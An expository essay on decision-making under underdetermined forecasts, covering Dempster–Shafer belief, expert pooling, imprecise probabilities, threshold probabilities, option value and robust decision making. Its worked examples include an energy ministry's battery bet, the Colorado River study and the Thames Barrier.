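Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence for a claim from evidence against it. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable says that a defendant is guilty, Belief in guilt is 0.8, but Belief in innocence is zero, because the other 20% is not evidence of anything.

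*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the theory with a six-sided die. Three faces are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Only one face definitely has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who has to name a probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars on the visible faces, but that assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

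Lohn writes such judgements as triplets of figures that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the last figure and divides the first by the sum of the first two, which again gives 1/3 for the die.

Suppose two experts on some catastrophe give the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Both convert to a probability of 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the world is random, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. The second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997.

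A policymaker could reasonably respond differently to the two experts. Further research can't improve the first expert's estimate, so the policymaker must decide whether a one-in-four risk justifies the cost of protection. The second expert's 25% could change quickly. If a test moved just 0.01 from ignorance to evidence against the catastrophe, the probability would fall to about 7%. An evidence-seeking measure, such as compulsory testing, would therefore be worth much more under the second expert's estimate than under the first's.

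The match between the two probabilities depends on how Lohn converts the triplets. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead would leave the first expert at 25% but put the second at 49.9%, and would raise the die's probability from 33% to 42%. The evidence does not settle which conversion is right, which supports Lohn's advice to ask experts about the evidence on each side as well as the probability.

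The same approach can show what a disagreement is about. Lohn cites a study in which one group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures. In that case the groups would agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. But nobody had asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments suggest they also differed on the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn also concedes that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities.

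### Combining experts who disagree

A ministry with two expert opinions usually wants to merge them, and merging is the most controversial part of Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20%. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and then how to treat the conflict between the experts. The table applies several methods to the same two numbers. The last row extends Lohn's pooling method to this case.

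| What the remainder means | How the analyst combines the experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both start by multiplying the experts' figures. In the second and third rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales the rest to sum to one, so 0.03 becomes 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.32.

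Discarding conflict can produce strange results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and the other is 99% sure that it is concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which seems more sensible when the doctors disagree so strongly.

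Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same reports, multiplying their figures counts those reports twice. Logarithmic pooling is meant for that situation and gives a result between the two opinions. Even with independent evidence, the 4.2% in the table assumes that both experts started at 50%, so that their estimates of 15% and 20% reflect evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 5%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and a Bayesian who combined it would get about 46%. A panel that reports only its members' final numbers doesn't give enough information to choose between these answers.

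### Choosing with a range

Suppose the ministry accepts a range of 3 to 30% for the battery. It can meet demand for electricity by building a gas power station, waiting for the battery, or importing electricity under a fixed contract. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of euros.

| Option | Battery fails | Battery arrives | Expected benefit at 3% | Expected benefit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
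| Gas station | 100 | −200 | 91 | 10 |
| Wait | −20 | 300 | −10.4 | 76 |
| Import | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

**Worst-case expected utility.** The ministry finds each option's lowest expected benefit within the range and chooses the option where that figure is highest. The worst cases are 10, −10.4 and 35, so the ministry imports. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule of this kind, as did the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

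Under a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, an option is admissible only if it has the highest expected benefit at some probability in the set. The gas station is best below about 19% and waiting is best above that, so both are admissible. The ministry must reject importing, which the worst-case rule selected, because it is never best. It needs some further reason to choose between the other two.

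The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested averaging each option's best and worst cases, weighted by the decision-maker's optimism. Equal weights give 50.5 for the gas station, 32.8 for waiting and 35 for importing, so the ministry builds the gas station. It would import instead if it gave the best case a weight below about 31%.

The choice of rule can decide whether the ministry builds a power station, so the ministry can't leave that choice to a technical adviser. Rules based on regret, which compare each option with the best one in each future, are another way to choose.

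Ellsberg proposed mixing the worst case with the decision-maker's best estimate, according to how much confidence that estimate deserves:

index = ρ × (expected benefit at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected benefit)

Here ρ is confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the ministry's best estimate for the battery is 10%, which makes the gas station worth 70. If ρ is 1/4, the station's index is 25 and the ministry imports. If ρ is 3/4, the index is 55 and the ministry builds the station, even though its best estimate hasn't changed.

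A Bayesian would object that this counts bad outcomes twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg's imagined decision-maker replies that a best guess is good enough when betting pennies, but that when more is at stake it is sensible to ask how much one could lose if the guess is poor. That is a fair defence of caution, but Ellsberg noted that the rule often favours familiar practices over innovations, because the consequences of an innovation are more ambiguous. A familiar practice can still be dangerous, and people may be wrong to think they understand its risks.

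### Ranges that never narrow, and bets refused

Ordinary evidence can't narrow a forecast that starts as a range of 0 to 100%. Suppose a laboratory result is ten times as likely if the battery will succeed as if it will fail. That result raises a 1% probability to 9% and a 50% probability to 91%, but leaves 0% and 100% unchanged. Every probability in between can still be reached from some starting value, so the range remains 0 to 100%.

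The statistician Peter Walley replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that total ignorance is a trivial starting point and nobody should expect much from it. Slightly narrower ranges allow learning, though sometimes slowly. The same laboratory result would turn the ministry's 3 to 30% into roughly 24 to 81%, which is wider than before. The range would shrink to between 97% and almost 100% only if the evidence favoured success by about a thousand to one. Updating a range this way also requires everyone to agree on how strongly the evidence favours success, and people who use different models often don't.

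Evidence can also make an exact probability vague. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a fair coin, writes a true statement on the heads side and its denial on the tails side, then paints over the markings that identify each side. The coin is tossed and lands with "this mine contains copper" facing up. Before the toss, an observer who knows nothing about the mine gave heads a probability of exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads only if the mine contains copper, so the observer's probability for heads is anywhere from 0 to 100%. This change is reasonable, even though it looks like a defect, because committee members with different views about the mine would be right to disagree about the coin after the toss.

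Elga's objection concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain at 10 to 80% and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But under a rule like Levi's, the person may refuse the first bet because the probability of rain could be above 60%, and then refuse the second because it could be below 40%. A ministry could make the same mistake by refusing to build a gas station because the battery may arrive, then refusing to prepare for the battery because it may not.

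Elga concluded that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. Always betting on the midpoint of the range would avoid the problem, but Elga pointed out that this brings back the precision the range was supposed to avoid. Weighting the best and worst cases equally has the same drawback in the ministry's example, because it leads to the same choice as a single probability of 16.5%.

Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, replied that one kind of rule for ranges does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), according to the encyclopedia. A person who follows the worst-case rule can avoid refusing both by looking ahead and seeing that accepting the first bet will make it worthwhile to accept the other, for a certain $5 instead of zero. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective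 probabilities be sharp?*, argued that Elga's assumptions were too strong and that people who use probability ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, countered several such replies by arguing that these people will bet unpredictably. A government can reduce this danger by planning related decisions together, but that is difficult when different departments make them years apart.

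### Probability and confidence

In spring 2011, American intelligence officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30 or 40% to 95%. President Obama later complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that analysts can always condense such a range into one number. In an NPR interview (KUNC, 2014), Friedman recommended a weighted average of the officials' views, with a separate statement of how confident they were.

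An underdetermined forecast lacks the evidence to set the weights, so the separate statement of confidence is the more useful part of the advice. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. The UN's climate panel also asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement. The ministry could report that its battery estimate rests on few relevant cases, that reasonable analysts' estimates range from 3% to 30%, and that a pilot factory will probably settle the matter within two years. Without the pilot factory, the ministry would have much less reason to wait, even if the range were the same.

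The value of waiting helps explain two American decisions. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that the Syrian site al-Kibar was a military facility, but they had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could not find the programme's other parts. The reactor there was years from producing weapons material and analysts could keep studying it, so President Bush chose not to attack. Analysts were less certain that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, but by spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to learn more and he might leave, so President Obama ordered the raid.

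Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and each kind of confidence. Support for waiting, on a seven-point scale, was above 5 when further study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to change it, support fell to 4.3 if the analysts largely agreed, but only to 5.0 if they disagreed substantially. Officials who react the same way to an underdetermined technology forecast may keep postponing a decision even when they can no longer improve the forecast.

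## When does an uncertain forecast still settle the decision?

The analysts' disagreement about the battery mattered to the decision on cancelling the gas power station only if the probability at which cancelling became worthwhile lay between their two estimates. To find out which choices depend on a disputed forecast of harm, officials need to calculate how likely the harm must be before a measure is worth its cost.

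### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability of a harm if nobody acts, and L the loss it would cause. A measure costs C and removes a share e of the risk. The expected loss is pL without the measure and p(1 − e)L with it, so the measure's expected benefit is the difference, peL. The measure is worthwhile if peL is greater than C, which means that p must be above the threshold probability:

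p* = C / (eL)

Suppose the energy ministry's new battery reaches the market, and engineers worry that a fire at a large storage site could poison a city's water. They agree that such a poisoning would cost €1,000 million, but their estimates of its probability run from 0.1% to 5%. The low estimates come from counting fires at sites with older batteries, and the high ones from extrapolating from a laboratory accident. The ministry is considering three measures. For simplicity, we assume that each would remove a fifth of the risk, so eL is 200. The table gives costs and benefits in millions of euros.

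| Measure | Cost | Threshold probability | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fault reports | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Fire walls | 1 | 0.5% | −0.8 | 9 |
| Moratorium on new sites | 20 | 10% | −19.8 | −10 |

The ministry should require fault reports and reject the moratorium, whichever engineers are right. Only its decision on fire walls depends on which engineers it believes. Whether a forecast of battery fires, or of an AI catastrophe, is too underdetermined to act on therefore depends on the action, so the question makes little sense until someone names one.

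With these figures, any measure that costs less than €0.2 million is worth its cost on every estimate, and any that costs more than €10 million is not worth it on any estimate. The engineers need to agree only about measures in between, and even there a narrower range helps only if it excludes the threshold. Research that narrowed the range to 1–5% would settle the question of the fire walls, while research that narrowed it to 0.1–1% would not, even though it would remove much more of the disagreement.

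The same arithmetic can justify acting when success is unlikely. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied it to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates argues that we should inquire even though we may never learn anything. Jeffrey assigned a value of 1,000 to knowledge and a small value to the effort, and found it rational to inquire even if the probability of success was only 0.001.

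### What the formula leaves out

The table assumes that the effectiveness of each measure, e, is known, but it is often as uncertain as p, because nobody has experience of preventing a harm that has never happened. If e could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, the threshold for fire walls could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Fault reports might not be justified at the lowest estimate of the risk, because their threshold could be as high as 0.5%. The moratorium's threshold could be as low as 4%, so it might be justified at the highest estimate. All three decisions would then depend on whose estimates the ministry believes.

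Disagreement about e can also offset disagreement about p. Perhaps the engineers who say 5% think these fires are almost impossible to contain, so walls would remove only 2% of the risk, while those who say 0.1% think walls would remove half of it. The expected benefits are then €1 million and €0.5 million. The two groups differ fiftyfold on the probability but only twofold on the value of the walls, and neither has a good reason to spend €1 million on them.

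Measures can also do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations did. Even fault reports could help a saboteur. If publishing them carried a 1% chance of an attack costing €50 million, the risk would add €0.5 million to their expected cost and raise their threshold from 0.05% to 0.3%. Not every estimate would then meet the threshold.

The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. Suppose the battery's manufacturer has to pay for the walls but would bear only €100 million of the losses from a fire. Its threshold is then 5%, ten times the ministry's. The city's residents pay nothing for the walls and would want them at any probability above zero. These parties could agree on every number and still disagree about the rule, so a better forecast would not end the dispute.

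If L is large enough, the formula also makes almost any measure worthwhile at a tiny probability, so some people distrust this kind of reasoning when the stakes are extreme.

### The value of finding out

If the choice does depend on the forecast, the ministry can pay for a study. Suppose a laboratory could establish which group of engineers is right, and until then the ministry gives the 0.1% and 5% estimates equal weight. The average probability is 2.55%, so building the walls has an expected net benefit of €4.1 million. With the study, the ministry would build them only if the higher estimate was right. It would then have an even chance of gaining €9 million or nothing, for an expected net benefit of €4.5 million before paying for the study. The value of the information is the difference, €0.4 million.

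The equal weights are arbitrary, but the ministry can still calculate the most that the study could be worth under any weights. The maximum is about €0.73 million, which occurs when the higher estimate has a weight of roughly 8% and the ministry has no preference between building the walls and leaving them out. A €2 million study would therefore cost more than it is worth for this decision, though it may be worthwhile if other cities can use the results. The study is worth nothing for the decisions on fault reports and the moratorium, because neither result would change them.

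### Keeping options open

A study takes time, and some choices made before it finishes cannot be undone. Two papers started the economic analysis of this problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a developer could build on but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both showed that a planner who uses today's average estimate of the land's future value, and ignores the chance of learning more, will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

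In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, committing to preserve a forest forever yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then choosing also yields 320 if the forest is valuable, but 140 if it isn't, because the owner can still turn it into farmland. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from postponing the decision, compared with the better of committing now to preservation or to farmland.

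In the ministry's case, the harm may happen during the delay. Suppose the laboratory needs a year, the two estimates again have equal weight, and the ministry can't recover the money it spends on walls. Waiting saves that money if the low estimate is right, but leaves the ministry with no protection against a fire in the first year. The table gives the expected net benefit, in millions of euros, of €1 million walls and of more elaborate €5 million walls that work equally well.

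| Share of the risk that falls in the first year | €1 million walls: build now | €1 million walls: wait | €5 million walls: build now | €5 million walls: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 4.25 | 0.1 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4.1 | 3.25 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 95% | 4.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

For the cheaper walls, waiting is better only if less than 8% of the risk falls in the first year. For the expensive walls, that threshold rises to 48%, because a mistaken purchase wastes more money. Building the expensive walls at once would still have a positive expected benefit. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) makes the general point that postponing a project can be best even when it is expected to pay for itself.

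In the last row, the ministry learns too late for the walls to be worth building. The laboratory may confirm the 5% estimate, which would show that the ministry should have built them earlier, but so little of the risk would remain by then that the walls would prevent an expected loss of only €0.5 million.

*Information and the concept of option value* shows that, in the kind of choice Arrow and Fisher studied, the gain from waiting can never exceed the value of the information. If no study is under way, the ministry gains nothing by waiting and bears the first year's risk. If the ministry gives the higher estimate a weight of 10% instead of 50%, waiting for the cheaper walls is better as long as less than 72% of the risk falls in the first year. Unless the timing is clear, the ministry's disagreement about whether to build can easily become a disagreement about whether to wait.

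It is unclear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter mentions a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what forests are worth mattered considerably more. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The small survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people care a good deal about being able to decide later.

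### Restrictions and deployments can both be irreversible

Keeping the status quo can cause irreversible damage, just as changing it can. Arrow and Fisher's result is nevertheless often taken as an argument for restraint, because the irreversible act in their example is construction. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which society pays a premium to freeze the status quo while it gathers information.

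Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, examined this possibility with polluted lakes. Sewage feeds algae, and trout decline. If the authority stops the pollution early enough, the trout may recover, perhaps after many years. If it acts later, another species may have replaced the trout, which then never return, even in clean water. An authority that controls pollution and later learns that the lake was safe can allow pollution again, but if it waits and learns that the lake was not safe, it has already lost the trout. Fisher and Hanemann call the time during which control can still help the critical period, and the authority may not know when it ends.

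Under the formula for option value, either acting now or waiting can be the cautious choice. The authority estimates how much later information would be worth if it acted now, and how much if it didn't. The difference corrects the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits in favour of whichever choice leaves more room to use what people learn.

In the battery case, this correction could favour either side. If hundreds of cities install the battery and scrap their gas plants, they may be unable to remove it quickly when a defect appears. But a moratorium could bankrupt the only manufacturer, and lifting it would not bring back the engineers or the factory. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover and warming is hard to reverse. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes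 that reversibility is a matter of degree. A one-year moratorium is easier to reverse than a ten-year one, and a battery is easier to remove from two sites than from two hundred.

A small trial can therefore be better than either committing or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares deploying a system at once, running a pilot and doing nothing until the technology improves. A company that waits keeps its money but learns nothing about how the system would work in its own offices. A pilot costs money, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the later choice. The paper also cites a warning that a series of decisions is an option only if the company can stop in practice, its possible losses are limited, and it has a later decision to make. A trial battery site would fail the first condition if politics prevented the ministry from ever closing it.

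Trials are less reassuring if the danger appears only at a large scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology, such as AI, that society can learn about by expanding it or by waiting. Expansion can't be reversed, and waiting delays the benefits. The company in charge may bear too little of the harm or receive too much of the gain. In their model, the best policy is to cap how far the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They judge policies by the worst case across what the company might know and want.

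This is a useful argument for limiting speed without setting a permanent ceiling, but it doesn't show how fast is too fast when a forecast is underdetermined. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is beneficial, and the regulator needs that probability to calculate the cap. Their results cover uncertainty about what the company learns and prefers, not disagreement among experts who hold rival models.

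### How much evidence is enough?

So far the ministry has taken its probabilities from the engineers and decided for itself how to weigh the errors. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether experts and decision-makers can divide the work this way.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why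 they thought that was sure enough. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a doctor needs to be surer than a vet that it contains no live virus. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe must get the answer wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

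Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so the question of how much evidence is enough returns. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but admitted that the objection was serious. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis. Such a theory is especially necessary when a forecast is underdetermined.

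Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make value judgements long before they report a result. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the last group could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote.

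A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look too safe, which may harm public health, while calling them all cancerous will tend to make it look too dangerous and may leave industry paying for needless rules. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help limit either bias, but most of the borderline cases were at the higher doses, where the pathologists could identify the dosed rats by other liver damage.

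The study also left open whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, which is consistent with a safe threshold. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1% increase, and an increase of that size would matter a great deal across a population of millions. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not. Underdetermination therefore occurs even in ordinary regulatory science with laboratory data. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a single two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

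Douglas's argument is convincing about judgements that outsiders can't easily see, such as how to classify a slide. But it doesn't follow that scientists should make every such judgement for the public, since they can often report the result under each reading and let a regulator compare them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends a similar conclusion for science advisers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. For instance, an adviser who has to call a risk either "low" or "moderate" must round a borderline case up or down.

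A forecaster can also count the cost of error twice. Suppose an engineer estimates the probability of a battery fire at 0.3% but reports 1%, because underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it. The ministry compares 1% with its threshold of 0.5% and builds the fire walls. But the formula for the threshold already includes the €1,000 million loss, and at 0.3% the walls cost more than they are worth. The engineer would help the ministry more by reporting 0.3% and explaining which rival models give other figures, since the threshold already accounts for the harm of underestimating the risk.

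## What does robust decision making do in place of prediction?

When some models put the probability of harm above the threshold and others put it below, officials can't use the threshold to settle the decision. They can still work out how each option would turn out under each model and look for one that does acceptably under all of them. People who use robust decision making (RDM) do this with a computer, looking for a robust strategy, meaning one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is best in none.

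The method grew out of an argument about war simulations at RAND. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force began a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces would fight, so RAND analysts who distrusted combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Part of the answer is that planners can use such a model to look for conditions that would make their plan fail.

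### From lists of uncertainties to thousands of futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes the method at book length and tries it on sustainable development in the twenty-first century. Analysts begin by listing the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the actions available, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures for judging the results. For the energy ministry, the uncertainties include when the new battery will arrive and how fast demand for electricity will grow. The actions are the power stations it could build, the relationships make up a computer model of the grid, and the measures might be cost and hours of blackout.

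The analysts then run each strategy through the model hundreds or even millions of times, each time with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. Each combination is one possible future. The analysts want these futures to differ as much as the evidence allows, in the hope that one will be close to what happens, whereas a conventional forecaster would look for the most likely one.

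*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still demonstrates the method with an early study that compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technologies. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the analysts selected 1,611 futures, keeping only combinations of inputs that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so the historical data left the emissions forecast highly underdetermined.

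### A regret table, and one more future

The analysts next compare the strategies across futures, often by their regret. A strategy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future. The table shows invented net benefits for the ministry in millions of euros, with regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Battery arrives early | Battery arrives late | No battery, steady demand | No battery, rising demand | Largest regret |
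|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas station | −150 (210) | 20 (40) | 100 (0) | 260 (0) | 210 |
| Small gas station with room for extra units | 0 (60) | 60 (0) | 80 (20) | 180 (80) | 80 |
| Imports | 60 (0) | 50 (10) | 30 (70) | 40 (220) | 220 |

Savage proposed choosing the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the small station. It is the best choice in only one of the four futures, but it is never more than 80 worse than the best choice.

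Now suppose an engineer points out that only one company makes the extra units, and that it may go bankrupt. The ministry adds a fifth future, in which demand rises, the battery never arrives and nobody can supply the units. The large station is still worth 260 in that future and imports are still worth 40, but the small station is worth only 30. The small station's largest regret rises to 230, while those of the large station and imports stay at 210 and 220. Under Savage's rule, the ministry should now build the large station.

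The rule gives a remote possibility as much influence as a probable one. Nobody has claimed that the bankruptcy is likely. If the ministry gave the fifth future a probability of 1% and divided the rest equally among the others, the small station would have an expected benefit of €79.5 million and the large one €59.5 million. Whoever decides which futures belong in the table can therefore strongly influence the result. Adding a strategy can also change the choice, because the new strategy may raise the best result, which the ministry uses to measure the others.

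RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 100, the small and large stations each pass in four of the five futures. With a limit of 50, the large station still passes in four but the small one in only two. This rule is less sensitive to a single bad case, but someone has to set the limit.

The ministry can respond better to the engineer's warning by changing the plan. Suppose it can buy the extra units now and store them, which costs €10 million in every future but gives the small station a benefit of 170 if the supplier fails. The small station's largest regret then falls to 90, well below that of any other strategy in the five-future table. Lempert and colleagues put most of their effort into this kind of revision.

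### Scenario discovery

Anyone can see why the small station fails when there are only five futures, but analysts need an algorithm to help when there are 20,000 futures and 30 uncertain inputs. Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. It came after the 2003 book, in which the analysts relied on graphs and computer searches for worst cases.

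The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The analyst first marks each future as a success or a failure. The futures are treated as points in a box with one dimension for each uncertain input. The algorithm tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the points, from each end of each dimension in turn. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats this on the smaller box. It is called "patient" because it removes only a few points at a time, which limits the effect of one poor cut.

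Suppose the ministry's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. After several cuts, the box contains only the 180 futures in which demand grows by more than 2% a year and the battery arrives after 2040. The plan fails in 150 of them, so the box covers 75% of all the failures, and 83% of the futures in it are failures. Further cuts would raise the 83% and lower the 75%. The analyst chooses a compromise, preferably one with few conditions, because officials can discuss two conditions much more easily than nine.

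The 83% depends on how the analysts chose the 1,000 futures. They didn't choose them by likelihood, so the figure isn't a forecast. The useful result is the pair of conditions, which narrows a broad argument about the future of energy to one about demand and a date.

People can reintroduce probabilities at this stage, once they know which ones matter. In the regret example, with the first four futures equally likely, the ordinary small station has the highest expected benefit if the chance of the bankruptcy future is below about 7%. Storing the extra units is best between about 7 and 12%, and the large station is best above that. Officials who disagree about the chance of bankruptcy can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice. Similarly, in the carbon tax study, taxes alone did best if climate damage would be small and new technologies would spread easily, and taxes combined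 with subsidies did best over most of the remaining range. The analysts then ran a computer search for a plausible counterexample among the inputs they had set aside, and found none.

### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications of robust decision making is a study of the Colorado River by the seven states that use its water and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's big federal dams. The study took nearly three years and covered the next 50, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming* (2012). RAND researchers joined the team to help find the conditions under which the water system would fail.

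The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the sequences came from measured flows, some from tree rings that record much older droughts, and some from climate models. Including tests of possible remedies, the team ran more than 100,000 simulations, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit.

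The states along the lower river depend on Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam. The analysts found that existing management would probably fail to keep the lake above 1,000 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The upstream states risked failing to deliver the water they owed only in drier conditions, with a long-term average below 13.8 million and an eight-year average below 11.2 million.

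These findings were useful because flows at the low end of the historical record were enough to endanger Lake Mead, which gave even a state official who rejected every climate model a reason to prepare. The upstream danger required flows lower than the recent record, so how likely it seemed depended more on what an official believed about climate change.

The team tested four packages of remedies and found that saving water in cities and on farms was useful in most futures. The analysts proposed starting with these measures and adding more expensive ones, such as desalination, if the river dried. But the study didn't commit the states to a plan. Working groups on farms, cities and the environment followed in 2013, as *Climate models help stakeholders make billion-dollar water decisions in Colorado basin* recounts. In 2019, the states agreed to larger cuts, linked to the level of Lake Mead.

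The drought was nevertheless longer and more severe than people expected, according to the DMDU Society's *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet in July 2022, its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s. The study had correctly described the danger a decade earlier without assigning it a probability, but that was not enough to get seven states to agree on who should give up water.

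### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The proposal to begin with cheap measures and add others later is an adaptive strategy. British planners have worked out such a strategy for the Thames in unusual detail. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates in east London that keeps North Sea storm surges out of the city. It opened in 1984, and its engineers intended it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a project called Thames Estuary 2100 to decide what should follow it. The project took six years and cost about £16 million.

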